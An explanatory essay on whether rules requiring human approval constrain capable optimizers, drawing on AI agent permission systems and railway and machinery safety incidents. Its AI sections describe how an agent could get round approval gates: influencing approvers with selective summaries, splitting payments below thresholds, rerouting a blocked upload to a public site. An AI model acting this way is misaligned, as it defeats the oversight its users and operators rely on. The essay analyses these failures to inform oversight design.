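# Rules That Require a Human to Act: Do They Constrain a Capable Optimizer?

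## What a rule that requires a human asks for, and how it can fail

Many safety rules allow a machine to act only if a person does a specified thing. A train may run only while the driver holds down a pedal. A factory press may close only when the operator has shut the guard in front of it. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out computer tasks by itself, may delete a file only after its user agrees. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

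Rules that require a human to act are human-involvement rules, and governments and companies now rely heavily on them for AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say that policymakers, developers and the organisations that use AI have converged on human oversight, but that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. The question is whether such a rule constrains a system or organisation that is looking for the easiest way to its goal, or whether the person's part becomes a formality.

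### Signal and judgement

A human-involvement rule exists to secure a person's own judgement of whether the act should go ahead. A machine can't detect that judgement, only a signal such as a held pedal, a closed guard or a click. On the train, the judgement is the driver's continuing assessment that it is safe to proceed, and the signal is pressure on the pedal. For the file, the judgement is the user's view that nobody needs it any more, and the signal is a keystroke. The press depends less on judgement, because a closed guard keeps hands out of the machine even when the operator isn't paying attention, whereas a click on "approve" protects people only if somebody thought before clicking.

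What links the signal to the judgement is a handful of assumptions, mostly unwritten:

- only the right person can produce the signal;
- that person examines the proposal before giving it;
- the material they examine is a fair picture of the act;
- the rule covers every act that could do the harm in question.

The machine ensures that a proposal is carried out only if the person gives the signal. Safety also requires the person to withhold the signal whenever a proposal is harmful, which the machine does not enforce. If the person would give the signal for every proposal, the machine's requirement is still met, but the person participates in name only.

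The same gap appears in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which defines a person as "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything meets this definition, but Baum and Laux say explicitly that this does not make the person an overseer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, separates ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are pro forma, an AI agent in finance has more autonomy than the policy states. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that "human in the loop" is now used to suggest safety without any account of what the human does.

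### Optimizers

How well the link holds depends partly on the optimizer pushing against it. An optimizer is anything that searches for ways to reach a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person, who was the optimizer, designed it that way, and which does no searching itself.

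The strict version fits a planning program well but is hard to apply to a company, because it is hard to say where a company's objective is stored. The essay *The ground of optimization* instead defines optimization by behaviour, as the tendency of a system to move from many starting points towards a small set of target states despite disturbances. This covers both a computer program solving a problem and a team of people building a house. It also gives a reason to worry about rules that require human involvement, because a new rule is one more disturbance to such a system. If a payments department has a target of 500 invoices a day and somebody adds an approval step, the department will tend to return to 500. It will preserve the approver's judgement only if judgement is part of the target, or if it can't reach 500 without it.

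A tired driver, a firm, an attacker and an AI system are all optimizers in this broad sense, but they differ in what they intend and what they can do. The driver wants to get through the shift, rarely intends any danger, and can do little more than change posture or rest something heavy on the pedal. A firm can change staffing, deadlines, software and job descriptions, and may weaken the check without anyone intending to. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that general-purpose AI tools can deliver the automation they promise only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed. If that is right, an organisation weakens the rule just by pursuing the savings it bought the tool for. An attacker intends the check to fail, and learns something from each refusal about what the checker looks for.

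An AI system may have no such intention, yet it can generate many options and use a refusal as information for its next attempt. Users usually want this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which a classifier model checks actions in the user's place. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The same ability lets an agent find alternatives that are not safer. Training is another source of pressure. Hubinger and colleagues count the learning algorithm that produces a model as an optimizer too, so if training rewards approved requests, it can favour models whose requests are approved, even though no model ever plans to get round anybody. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related feedback loop, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

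### Four ways to fail

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers but requires the finance manager to approve payments above 10,000 dollars. The company wants the manager's judgement on whether it owes this sum to this supplier, payable to this bank account. The signal of that judgement is a click that the payment system logs under the manager's name. The rule can fail in four ways, one for each assumption that links the signal to the judgement.

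The rule is defeated when someone or something other than the required person produces the signal. For example, the manager might give a clerk the password before going on holiday, someone might write a script that presses the button whenever a request appears, or the agent might find the manager's login details in a shared folder and use them. The log then contains an approval that the manager knows nothing about.

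Habituation means that the person gives the signal by routine, without judging. Suppose the manager receives 60 requests a day, each takes three minutes to check properly, and one in 500 is wrong. Careful checking takes three hours a day and turns up a problem about once in eight working days. A manager who clicks without reading is right 99.8% of the time and has those three hours for other work, so habituation can develop without an adversary. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests and stop paying close attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise warns that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but the rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless or the requests are harmless.

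With influence, the person does judge, but on material that the optimizer has shaped. In a summary for the manager, the agent truthfully writes that a 14,000 dollar payment is for an overdue invoice and that a penalty starts tomorrow, but leaves out that the supplier's bank details changed last week. The manager reads the summary, thinks it over and gives a sincere approval, which goes on record.

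A randomized trial suggests how strongly an AI can influence people without deceiving them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyse a data set with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option. Participants, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

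Both options were defensible every time, so the trial does not show that experts accept errors at this rate. The lean assigned for the final recommendation also had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But the trial does show that experts can sincerely regard a conclusion as their own when a coin flip largely settled it. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. A finance manager meets this test if they can open the contract and telephone the supplier, but not if they see only the agent's summary.

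The last route is avoidance, where the agent reaches the same result through an act the rule does not cover. The agent could pay the 14,000 dollars as two instalments of 7,000, or book it as a refund if the rule mentions only payments. This requires no cunning, since an agent whose first attempt fails will often just try something else. In one internal incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it, but a rule that required approval only for uploads to the internal drive would not have.

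An auditor who sees only the payment log cannot tell defeat, habituation and influence apart, because each leaves the same entry as a careful approval, while avoidance leaves no entry. The failures also need different fixes, and some fixes for one failure make another worse. A fingerprint reader makes defeat harder but doesn't stop a manager from approving requests by habit. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 dollars to 1,000 prevents some payment splitting, but it sends the manager many more requests, and frequent requests are what caused the habituation. Better summaries demand less of the manager's attention but give whoever writes them more influence.

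### Approval, supervision and review

Under the payment rule, the system must wait for a person's approval before it acts. A rule can instead require supervision, where the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop it, or review, where a person examines acts that have already taken effect and can change only what happens next. In the payment example, a treasurer who has an hour to cancel any outgoing transfer is supervising, and an auditor who samples last month's transfers is reviewing.

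Baum and Laux use "gate" for a person who must approve an action and "switch" for a person who may intervene. The two have opposite effects when the person is absent, although the change from one to the other can look small. On an older scale of automation that they discuss, it is the step from a computer that acts if the human approves to one that gives the human a limited time to veto. A payment that needs the finance manager's approval waits if the manager is ill, whereas a payment that the treasurer can only stop goes out if the treasurer is ill, and the log looks the same as if the treasurer had watched and been satisfied. For this kind of reason, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Habituation removes the gate's advantage, because when a manager approves everything out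 of habit, payments go out unchecked, as they do when the treasurer is absent.

Each position has its own weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring requires a way to tell bad actions from merely unusual ones, and a reviewer of overall results notices harm to an individual late. The book also describes approval of every action as impossible for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. This seems too strong, since Claude Code's Manual mode does ask about most consequential actions, though it is doubtful how long people keep reading the requests.

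Supervision differs from review in that the person can still intervene before the act takes effect. Baum and Laux stress that the amount of time that passes does not matter. If the company holds all transfers until a check on Friday, the person who does the check can still stop a transfer that the agent prepared four days earlier. If the agent sends the money and asks for approval one second later, the manager can no longer stop the transfer. A request made after an irreversible step is only a notification, even if it includes a "reject" button. The order of events therefore matters as much as the existence of a request. *Agent-Native Applications* lists the parts of a review: pause the action, show the reviewer the context, record the decision, and resume according to the reviewer's input. Without the pause, the other steps only produce a record. The irreversible step may also come earlier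 than the one named in the rule. If the agent accepted the supplier's contract on Monday and requests approval for the payment on Thursday, the manager can refuse, but the company still owes the money.

### Three answers

People who study these rules disagree about whether they constrain an optimizer, and they give roughly three answers. Some say the rule binds, because a system that cannot act without a human's signal must stop at a point where a competent person can refuse. Even the critical *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* accepts that oversight is workable for narrow tools built for a role the person can oversee. Others say the rule weakens over time, because, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, long use of an automated system reduces the attention and skill its overseer needs. A third answer is to move the human to another point in the process. Anthropic did this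 in August 2026, when it began making the classifier the default check on Claude Code's individual actions, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

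## Presence and response: dead-man controls and vigilance devices

Railways relied on rules requiring human involvement long before software companies did, and when such a rule fails, investigators examine the cab and publish their findings. The simplest enforcement device is the dead-man control, which the driver must hold continuously and which stops the train when released. Engineers later added devices that demand a response at intervals, warnings that the driver must acknowledge when approaching a signal, and equipment that brakes the train whatever the driver does. Most of these additions fixed a weakness in an earlier device, and each can be judged by how much it reveals about the driver.

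### A pedal that a limp leg could hold

On 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve about two kilometres south of Waterfall station in New South Wales. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The train entered the curve at about 117 km/h, where the limit was 60. The official inquiry, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart problem, soon after leaving the station. The train kept accelerating at full power.

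The train had a dead-man control, which is designed for this event. The driver could satisfy it by keeping the power controller's handle twisted or by holding a foot pedal in its central position. When the driver used the pedal, too little or too much pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. The components worked correctly when investigators tested them after the crash. Most likely, something kept pressing the pedal with the right force after the driver stopped driving.

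Investigators' measurements make this plausible. They tested the pedal from the crashed train and five others of the same type. A driver had to press deliberately to set the pedal, with a force of 83.8 to 95.6 newtons, roughly the weight of 8.5 to 10 kilograms. The driver could then keep the train moving with about half that force, because the pedal released only when the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The specification set no minimum for the release force.

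People at the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known of the problem since the trains entered service. In November 1988 one of its instructors wrote to the project manager that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal if the feet were at the front of the plate. Jamming the feet under a heater above the pedal also held it. The manufacturer replied two years later that it could not reproduce the effect. In March 1991 it accepted that the effect was possible in theory, but only for a driver who weighed more than 115 kilograms (the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118).

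To test what would happen if such a driver lost consciousness, the investigators put three police volunteers of the same height and weight in a simulator and had them pretend to lose consciousness. A person weighing more than 110 kilograms held the pedal down by leg weight alone when both feet were well forward. A volunteer of the driver's build could hold it down with one foot and crossed legs if the seat was far enough back, or with a knee caught under the desk or a foot caught under the heater. The investigators repeated some of the tests on a moving train, in a cab that wasn't being used to drive it, and got similar results. The twist grip also stayed in position sometimes, but not reliably.

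A test with three volunteers of the same build can show that the pedal could stay down, but not how often it would, and it provides little evidence about lighter drivers. The investigators concluded only that the driver's legs had probably held it down. They also considered whether he had fallen asleep. He had just returned to early shifts after five weeks' leave, and if the medical evidence was set aside, there was still strong evidence for fatigue and brief episodes of sleep. Whether he was asleep or unconscious makes no difference to the pedal, because his legs would weigh the same.

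Nobody intended it, but this was defeat in the sense used earlier, because the signal still reached the machine when the person was no longer meaningfully producing it. The pedal's signal is evidence that something weighing about as much as a resting leg is on the plate. It is good evidence that the driver hasn't left the seat, weaker evidence that the driver is conscious, and no evidence that the driver is watching the track. The NSW Ministry of Transport noted that the system's designers had never intended it to catch lapses of attention, and the manufacturer's solicitors argued that nobody can design a dead-man pedal without limitations.

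That seems fair to the manufacturer, but the rest of the railway had come to rely on the pedal as if it had no flaws. The Authority's medical procedures for drivers assumed that the dead-man system would always work, so a flaw in the pedal also weakened the case for the existing medical checks. Routine inspection would not have revealed the flaw. Every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal with a foot until an indicator light came on, which did not test whether the brakes would come on with a limp foot resting on the pedal. Over twelve years of letters and risk assessments, the only change the investigators could find was to the direction in which the handle twisted, made because drivers were injuring their hands and arms.

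The other defence against a collapsed driver was the guard, who rode at the far end of the train and could apply the emergency brakes. This was supervision as described in the previous section, because the train carried on unless the guard stepped in. Nobody had trained the guard to recognise a train that was out of control. The train had been running fast for a quarter of an hour before Waterfall, but other drivers often exceeded the limit on the same stretch, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. The guard realised something was wrong only when the train did not brake at the usual place, which was too late. Both human-involvement rules in force on the train depended on somebody noticing that an action had not been taken.

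### Flagsticks, weights and a trolley

Some drivers told the Waterfall investigators that they knew of colleagues who deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging the stick of a red flag, kept in the cab, between it and the desk. Under the desk in the rear car of the crashed train, the investigators found marks that a flagstick fitted well. They then examined a random sample of 29 cars from other trains and found similar marks in every one. In eight of those cars, someone had also stuck a gum-like substance in the foot well, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. The investigators also heard of drivers using elastic bands and bags to defeat the twist grip.

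The marks in all 29 cars don't show how many drivers wedged the pedal, because drivers share cars. A fairly small number of people moving from train to train could have marked the whole fleet over fifteen years. Maintenance workers were also said to have used flags this way, though the investigators thought drivers were the more likely source. They found no evidence that the driver who died had ever wedged the pedal, and the crash can be explained without it.

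The two kinds of defeat require opposite repairs. A stiffer pedal would be harder for an unconscious driver to hold down, but it would also be harder for a conscious driver to hold for a whole shift, so more drivers would want to wedge it. Drivers were already reporting something like repetitive strain injury from the dead-man controls.

Canadian railways had already had this problem. On 8 February 1986, a freight train passed stop signals near Hinton, Alberta, ran onto a single-track section and hit an oncoming passenger train, killing 23 people. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision*, by the judge who led the inquiry (Foisy, 1986), found that engineers (the drivers, in Canadian usage) routinely disabled the dead-man's pedal simply by placing a weight on it. The weight was often a worn-out brake shoe, according to UrbanToronto's *Hinton train collision*, an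 account posted on a discussion forum. Employees, unions, managers and the regulator had all long known of the practice, but none had dealt with it.

No one knows whether the pedal had been weighted that morning, because the collision destroyed the leading locomotive. According to Foisy's report, the train would have stopped if the pedal had been working properly and the engineer's foot had come off it in time. Both conditions are uncertain. The engineer, who was in poor health, had slept at most three and a half hours before the trip and might have been ill, asleep or not looking.

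The report describes how a whole organisation can let a safety check lapse. Foisy wrote that safety rules had become "background" and ritual in the railway's culture. The conductor at the back of the freight train was supposed to confirm the signals with the front by radio and apply the emergency brake if nobody answered, but did not apply the brake. An official who examined only the crews who moved trains in the area that morning found 19 possible rule violations, many of them in plain view of other employees. To check for tiredness, the company only asked employees to state that they were fit for work, although its own scheduling and pay system encouraged very long shifts.

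Operators can also deliberately defeat dead-man controls on equipment much simpler than a locomotive. On 26 May 2024, a hand trolley carrying equipment ran away down a railway line at North Rode in Cheshire, towards a group of track workers. It had travelled about 1,100 metres and was moving at around 20 miles per hour when two of the staff saw it and shouted. Everyone got clear. The trolley had a failsafe brake, a hand-operated version of a dead-man pedal, which should hold the trolley unless a person is actively keeping the brake off. The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Runaway of a trolley and subsequent collision at North Rode, Cheshire* (2025) reports that the operator had intentionally defeated that function. The design made this possible, and the brake was tiring to use.

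The operator also did not know that a trolley could run away at that spot. The line fell by an average of 1 in 176, or less than six millimetres per metre, which is hard to see. On ground that looks level, holding a brake off by hand must seem pointless, and defeating the brake saves that effort immediately (the next section discusses why defeating a control is so often rewarding). As at Hinton, the practice was no secret. RAIB found that people in the industry knew operators were defeating the brakes on this type of trolley, and it named the lack of effective action as a probable underlying factor.

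The dead-man control is still useful. If a driver collapses and lets go, falls from the seat or walks out of the cab, the brakes apply within seconds and the train stops after covering its braking distance. A train that stops safely with an ill driver aboard does not get a public inquiry, so the record of investigations consists almost entirely of failures and can't yield a failure rate. The record does show that the signal is easy to imitate, because the pedal responds to a steady force and almost any object can supply one.

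### Asking for a response

The vigilance device addressed that weakness by requiring the driver to do something at intervals, which a brake shoe can't do. Canadian National, the freight railway at Hinton, was installing a version called the reset safety control. The engineer had to touch one of six main controls in the cab or press a reset button every so often. If the engineer did neither, a light blinked and an alarm sounded, and if there was still no response, the brakes came on. Devices in Australia followed the same sequence.

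At Hinton, the freight train's second locomotive had a reset safety control, but the lead locomotive did not. The railway had agreed with the engineers' union to put locomotives with more comfortable cabs in front, regardless of their safety device, and had not given those locomotives priority when fitting the new device. Foisy concluded that the collision would in all likelihood not have happened if the lead locomotive had had the device. That conclusion is persuasive if the engineer was unconscious, but less so if the engineer was drowsy and could still slap a button when an alarm went off. The evidence does not establish which was the case.

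The timing at Waterfall is known more exactly. The train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power, which was probably the driver's last action. Sydney's suburban trains had no vigilance device, although several other types of train in the state did. An older device with a long cycle might not have completed it before the train overturned. Only the newer kind could complete its cycle in under 60 seconds, because ordinary movements of the controls restart its count and it also takes account of speed.

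A study for the Special Commission of Inquiry, the judicial inquiry into the crash, applied the device fitted to the state's double-deck intercity trains to the speeds and times of that morning and concluded that it would have prevented the accident. The investigators' own analysis said only that it "could have". They calculated that the device would have slowed the train by at least 10 km/h within the 70 seconds. A reduction of 10 km/h from 117 km/h leaves 107 km/h, about 3 km/h below the speed of about 110 km/h at which the train would overturn.

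For the same reason the NSW Ministry of Transport declined to treat vigilance control as a full substitute or back-up for the dead-man system. On a different stretch of line, a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest cycle takes. A train at 117 km/h covers nearly two kilometres in a minute. The dead-man control has no such delay, since the brakes come on as soon as the driver lets go. The pedal is quick but easy to prop, and the vigilance device is hard to prop but slow, which is a reason to have both. (Putting the lessons of Waterfall into practice took a long time in any case. The national rail safety regulator, ONRSR, and its predecessor issued quarterly reports on the government's response from 2005 until 2020.)

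Demanding a response every 30 seconds instead of every 60 halves the longest stretch without one, but a driver with nothing else to do must then respond 120 times an hour. On the approach to Hinton, the freight train climbed for an hour and forty minutes at full throttle and about 20 miles per hour, while the crew sat in a hot, noisy cab and passed scenery they had seen many times. Responding every 30 seconds on that climb would have meant 200 identical responses, which could well train a reflex. Linking the device to the driver's tasks avoids many of these demands, because a driver who is busy with the controls doesn't also have to press the button. However, the device then counts any movement of the controls as a response, including a mistaken one.

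A response within the last minute is better evidence than a held pedal because it shows that somebody was awake enough to hear an alarm or see a light and move a hand. It doesn't show how alert that person was. To study how use of a dead-man's pedal related to vigilance, Coblentz, Cabon and Ignazi had to measure vigilance separately, by recording the brain's electrical activity during a monotonous simulated drive (*Human operator efficiency in monotonous transport operations*, 1989).

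### Warnings cancelled by reflex

Another limitation of a vigilance device is that its alarm sounds because time has passed, regardless of what lies ahead. Britain's Automatic Warning System instead tied the required response to the signals on the line, so the driver had to act when attention mattered most.

The Department of Transport's *Report on the Collision that occurred on 4th March 1989 at Purley* (1990) explains how the warning system worked. About 187 metres before each signal, magnets between the rails triggered a sound in the cab. If the signal was green, a bell rang and the driver needed to do nothing. Otherwise, a horn sounded, and the brakes came on automatically unless the driver pressed a button within three seconds. Pressing the button silenced the horn and turned an indicator disc to black and yellow as a reminder.

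On this line, a driver approaching a red signal would normally pass a double yellow and then a single yellow. The horn was the same for all three, and most of the time the right thing to do after pressing the button was to carry on. The region's chief traction inspector told the inquiry that a driver who saw a double yellow on the approach to Purley would cancel the warning and start to brake only some 200 yards past the signal, with the single yellow in view. Trains often had to slow or stop for T168, the signal at the end of the platform at Purley, but it often cleared as they arrived. One driver described it changing half an hour before the collision, as the train crawled along the platform.

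Two other drivers told the inquiry that they had passed red signals in this way. In 1984 the first was running under a series of double yellows, cancelling the horn each time, and failed to notice that the latest signal was a single yellow. The next signal, T168, was red, and the train passed it by about the length of a coach. The driver accepted responsibility, but said that repeatedly resetting the warning under double yellows had become an almost automatic reaction. In April 1986 the second driver was following a series of single yellows, each of which changed to double yellow as the train approached. When one did not change, the driver reset the warning as before and let the train run, then suddenly realised what had happened. The train stopped two or three coach lengths past the red signal.

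Both drivers were awake and at the controls, and both answered every warning in time. The railway disciplined both of them. The system recorded nothing wrong in either case, because pressing the button satisfied the rule. This is habituation in the sense used earlier, because the drivers had learned, correctly, that pressing the button and carrying on was nearly always the right response.

Drivers could not wait until they saw the red signal to brake. According to the Department of Transport, a driver could see the signal, T168, from about 293 metres, but a train travelling at 80 miles per hour needed about 990 metres to stop. A driver who braked fully at first sight of it would still be doing about 55 miles per hour at the place where the trains collided in 1989. Drivers therefore had to decide to brake at the yellow signal, where the horn sounded exactly as it had for signals that needed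 no braking yet.

The accounts of two drivers at one signal are weak evidence, and both drivers were explaining their own mistakes. However, an earlier inquiry had reached a similar view. A railway enthusiast who posts as eastwestdivide quotes the official report on a collision near Wembley Central on 11 October 1984. The report considered it entirely possible that the driver's mind had wandered, and that he had cancelled the warnings and kept holding down the dead-man's handle without realising it. If so, both devices were receiving the correct inputs from a driver who wasn't paying attention. The report described such cases as rare but well documented, mostly where one train was closely following another and repeatedly meeting caution signals.

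The Wembley report was doubtful about vigilance devices. They could guard to some extent against a handle held down by mistake, but their demands for a response have to be sensibly spaced, and a lapse as short as the driver's at Wembley could fall between them. The report also defended the warning system, which it said had undoubtedly reduced the number of collisions. The horn will rouse a driver who has missed a signal through fog or distraction, and the brakes apply automatically if the driver does not respond at all, but the system does not help when a driver acknowledges the warning by reflex, before taking it in.

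### The same sequence in cars

Cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over, have gone through much of this in about a decade. Many manufacturers chose to check on the driver with a sensor that measures the small twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car displays a reminder, then sounds an alarm, and eventually slows down or switches the assistance off. This combines a dead-man control with the cycle of a vigilance device. It has the same weakness as the pedal, because a weight hung on one side of the wheel also produces a twisting force.

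Sellers soon offered such weights ready-made online, so car owners did not have to improvise as a railway driver had with a flagstick. One of these products, the Autopilot Buddy, clipped to the steering wheel of a Tesla and kept the reminders from appearing. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered the company behind it to stop selling it.

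A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, shows that most drivers don't need a device to satisfy an attention monitor. It followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, and this mostly stopped the warnings from escalating. The sample is small and covers only one model of car, and both the software and the monitoring have changed since. A three-second response shows that the drivers could hear the reminder and had a hand free, so the system would have detected a driver who had passed out. But the easiest way to satisfy it was to learn to nudge the wheel, which a driver can do while looking at a phone.

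The regulator also concluded that these checks might not be enough to prevent misuse, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen them. Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The obvious next fix is a camera that follows the driver's eyes and head, which a weight on the wheel or a nudge from somebody looking down would not defeat. But a camera detects only where drivers are looking, not whether they are paying attention, and the driver at Purley was presumably looking out of the front window.

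### When the driver is awake and wrong

Drowsiness was not a factor in New Zealand on 2 August 2024, when a freight train passed two red signals at Kereone, on the line between Hamilton and Tauranga. A maintenance truck fitted with rail wheels had left the main line a few minutes earlier and was standing in the loop beside it. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Freight train MR1 Signal passed at danger and near miss with HRV* (2026) put the margin between the train and a possible collision at about three minutes and 35 seconds.

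The driver was busy throughout. In the two minutes before the first red signal, the driver sounded the horn to greet somebody beside the track, eased the throttle back to idle for a curve, passed a signal that meant "caution to stop", and then opened the throttle again to hold speed up the hill. After passing the red signal at 51 km/h, the driver saw the truck, sounded the horn again, stood up and waved to its operator. When the control room radioed, the driver reported that the signals had been clear. Tests found that the signals were working, and it was virtually certain that both had been red.

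The Commission thought the driver had probably seen what they expected to see. Before setting off, the driver had checked the day's bulletin and a tracking application and found no other traffic on the route. The driver could have learned of the truck from a conversation on the open radio channel, but was very likely distracted by a personal phone and did not hear it. The curve also made the caution signal harder to read from close up, and its yellow light was harder to read than the red one below it.

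A vigilance device could hardly have helped here, because it detects the absence of a response, and this driver was moving the throttle, sounding the horn and waving. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission lists vigilance devices, along with training, rules and rosters, among the measures KiwiRail, the operator, uses to try to prevent trains from passing red signals, and observes that these measures rely largely on human performance. All of them rest on the assumption that an awake, competent driver will read the signal correctly. The driver at Kereone was awake and had passed a competence check a month earlier, but misread three signals in a row.

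Automatic train protection would have changed the outcome. It compares the train's position and speed with how far the train has permission to go, and brakes if the train is about to exceed that limit, without requiring any action from the driver. The Commission considered it virtually certain (a probability above 99% on its scale) that the European version of this equipment would have stopped the train before any point where a collision could occur, but only likely that the train would have stopped before the first red signal. Foisy had similarly argued in 1986 that the dead-man's pedal and the reset safety control both depended on the crew's behaviour, whereas equipment that enforced the signals itself would have made the Hinton collision virtually impossible.

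Figures from New Zealand support the same conclusion. Auckland's commuter trains, which have the European system, passed 0.77 red signals per million kilometres in 2024. On KiwiRail's main lines, the figure for 2025 was 3.2, against the company's benchmark of 1.0. The comparison is rough because it covers different years and sets one operator's commuter trains in a single city against another operator's trains across the whole country. These numbers can't show how much of the gap is due to the equipment. The mechanism provides a stronger argument than the statistics, because a train that brakes by itself at the limit of its authority doesn't need the driver to have understood the signal.

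This success is awkward for the question of whether human-involvement rules bind, because the rule that worked best was the one that stopped depending on the person's signal. But automatic train protection can do this because somebody has already stated, in a form a machine can check, where each train may go and how fast. It enforces only that limit. The railway still needs a driver who is looking, to respond to a person on the track or notice that the limit itself is wrong. In Wellington in November 2019, a train passed a red signal and ran towards another coming the opposite way. Both drivers saw what was happening, and the trains stopped 31.8 metres apart.

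Automatic protection also works only where someone has paid to install it. New Zealand has several such systems, each covering part of the network or part of the fleet. The line through Kereone had none, and neither did the maintenance vehicles that share the track with trains.

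## Incentives: why people defeat interlocks on machines

An interlock keeps a factory machine from running unless its guard is closed. Like automatic train protection, it works whether or not the operator is paying attention. But the operator can reach the interlock, often with just a screwdriver, and many operators disable it. Accident insurers in Germany and the safety regulator in Britain have studied why.

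### How an interlock gets in the way

A common interlock consists of a switch on the machine's frame and a metal tongue, called an actuator, on the door. When the door closes, the actuator slides into the switch and the machine can run at full speed. When the door opens, the actuator comes out and the machine stops or slows down sharply. The switch detects only the actuator, so an operator who unscrews it from the door and leaves it in the switch can run the machine at full speed with the door open.

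An interlock is no trouble while a machine makes the same part all day, but it gets in the way when somebody has to watch the work closely or touch it. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a typical case in a 2006 report on defeated guards. On a computer-controlled lathe, which spins a metal workpiece against a tool, the operator finds the program's starting point by moving the tool until it just touches the metal. The workpiece must spin at about 1,000 revolutions per minute for this, or the tool may be damaged. Smoothing the workpiece with emery cloth requires more than 1,000. The view through the window is poor, but the European standards of the time allowed at most 50 revolutions per minute with the door open. The same limit applied to a milling machine in the report, whose cutter had to turn at 5,000 revolutions per minute or more to withstand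 contact with the metal.

Accidents happen during these jobs. Controls Drives Automation reports that in May 2014 a British worker was seriously injured while polishing a shaft with emery cloth in a lathe with a defeated guard. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes another British case, in which an experienced machinist almost lost a finger while reaching into a milling machine with a stick to clear swarf (metal chips). Somebody had dismantled the interlock at least two years earlier.

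### How common defeat is

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), produced for the German insurers, combined a short questionnaire for about 1,000 safety experts with a detailed study of about 200 machines with defeated guards. Its best-known result is a tampering rate of 37%, but accounts differ on what that is a percentage of. In a press release that DGUV still publishes, the insurers wrote that at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines had been tampered with.

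The 37% figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking, not of machines. The questionnaire wording in DGUV's annex to the report shows that respondents estimated what percentage of protective devices on machines were permanently tampered with, and what percentage temporarily. The average answers were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to about 37%. A machine can have several devices, so the share of machines with at least one defeated device could well be higher, but the survey didn't measure it.

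These are averages of personal estimates that varied widely, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 20 percentage points, about as large as the averages themselves. Inspectors' answers added up to 38%, and those of company safety specialists to 32%. Respondents also attributed about a quarter of accidents at machines to tampering, and those estimates varied just as widely. Nobody could check that figure, because the official accident statistics had no code for a defeated guard. A hint that doesn't depend on estimates comes from switch manufacturers, who privately told DGUV's researchers that they sold considerably more actuators than switches, although each switch needs only one. Some of the extra actuators must have replaced damaged ones, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

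DGUV's later *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) surveyed 839 people, most of them safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and 17.2% for certain tasks only.

The 37% and 27% figures can't be compared to tell whether defeat has become rarer, because the first is a share of devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines across many industries. The earlier survey also went to inspectors and people on safety courses, while the later one reached people through trade fairs, journals and social media. Among companies working in wood and metal, the later survey's closest match to the earlier sample, the estimate was 39.6% of machines. When asked about the past ten years, 57% of respondents thought defeat had become rarer and 19% thought it had become more common, but there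 is no measurement of the trend to compare with these opinions.

The news item *GERMANY* (2022), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, cites the same survey for a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year from safeguards that were defeated, mostly with company management's tolerance. The survey asked whether such an accident had ever happened at the respondent's company (26% said yes), not how many had, so the total must rest on some further calculation and is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

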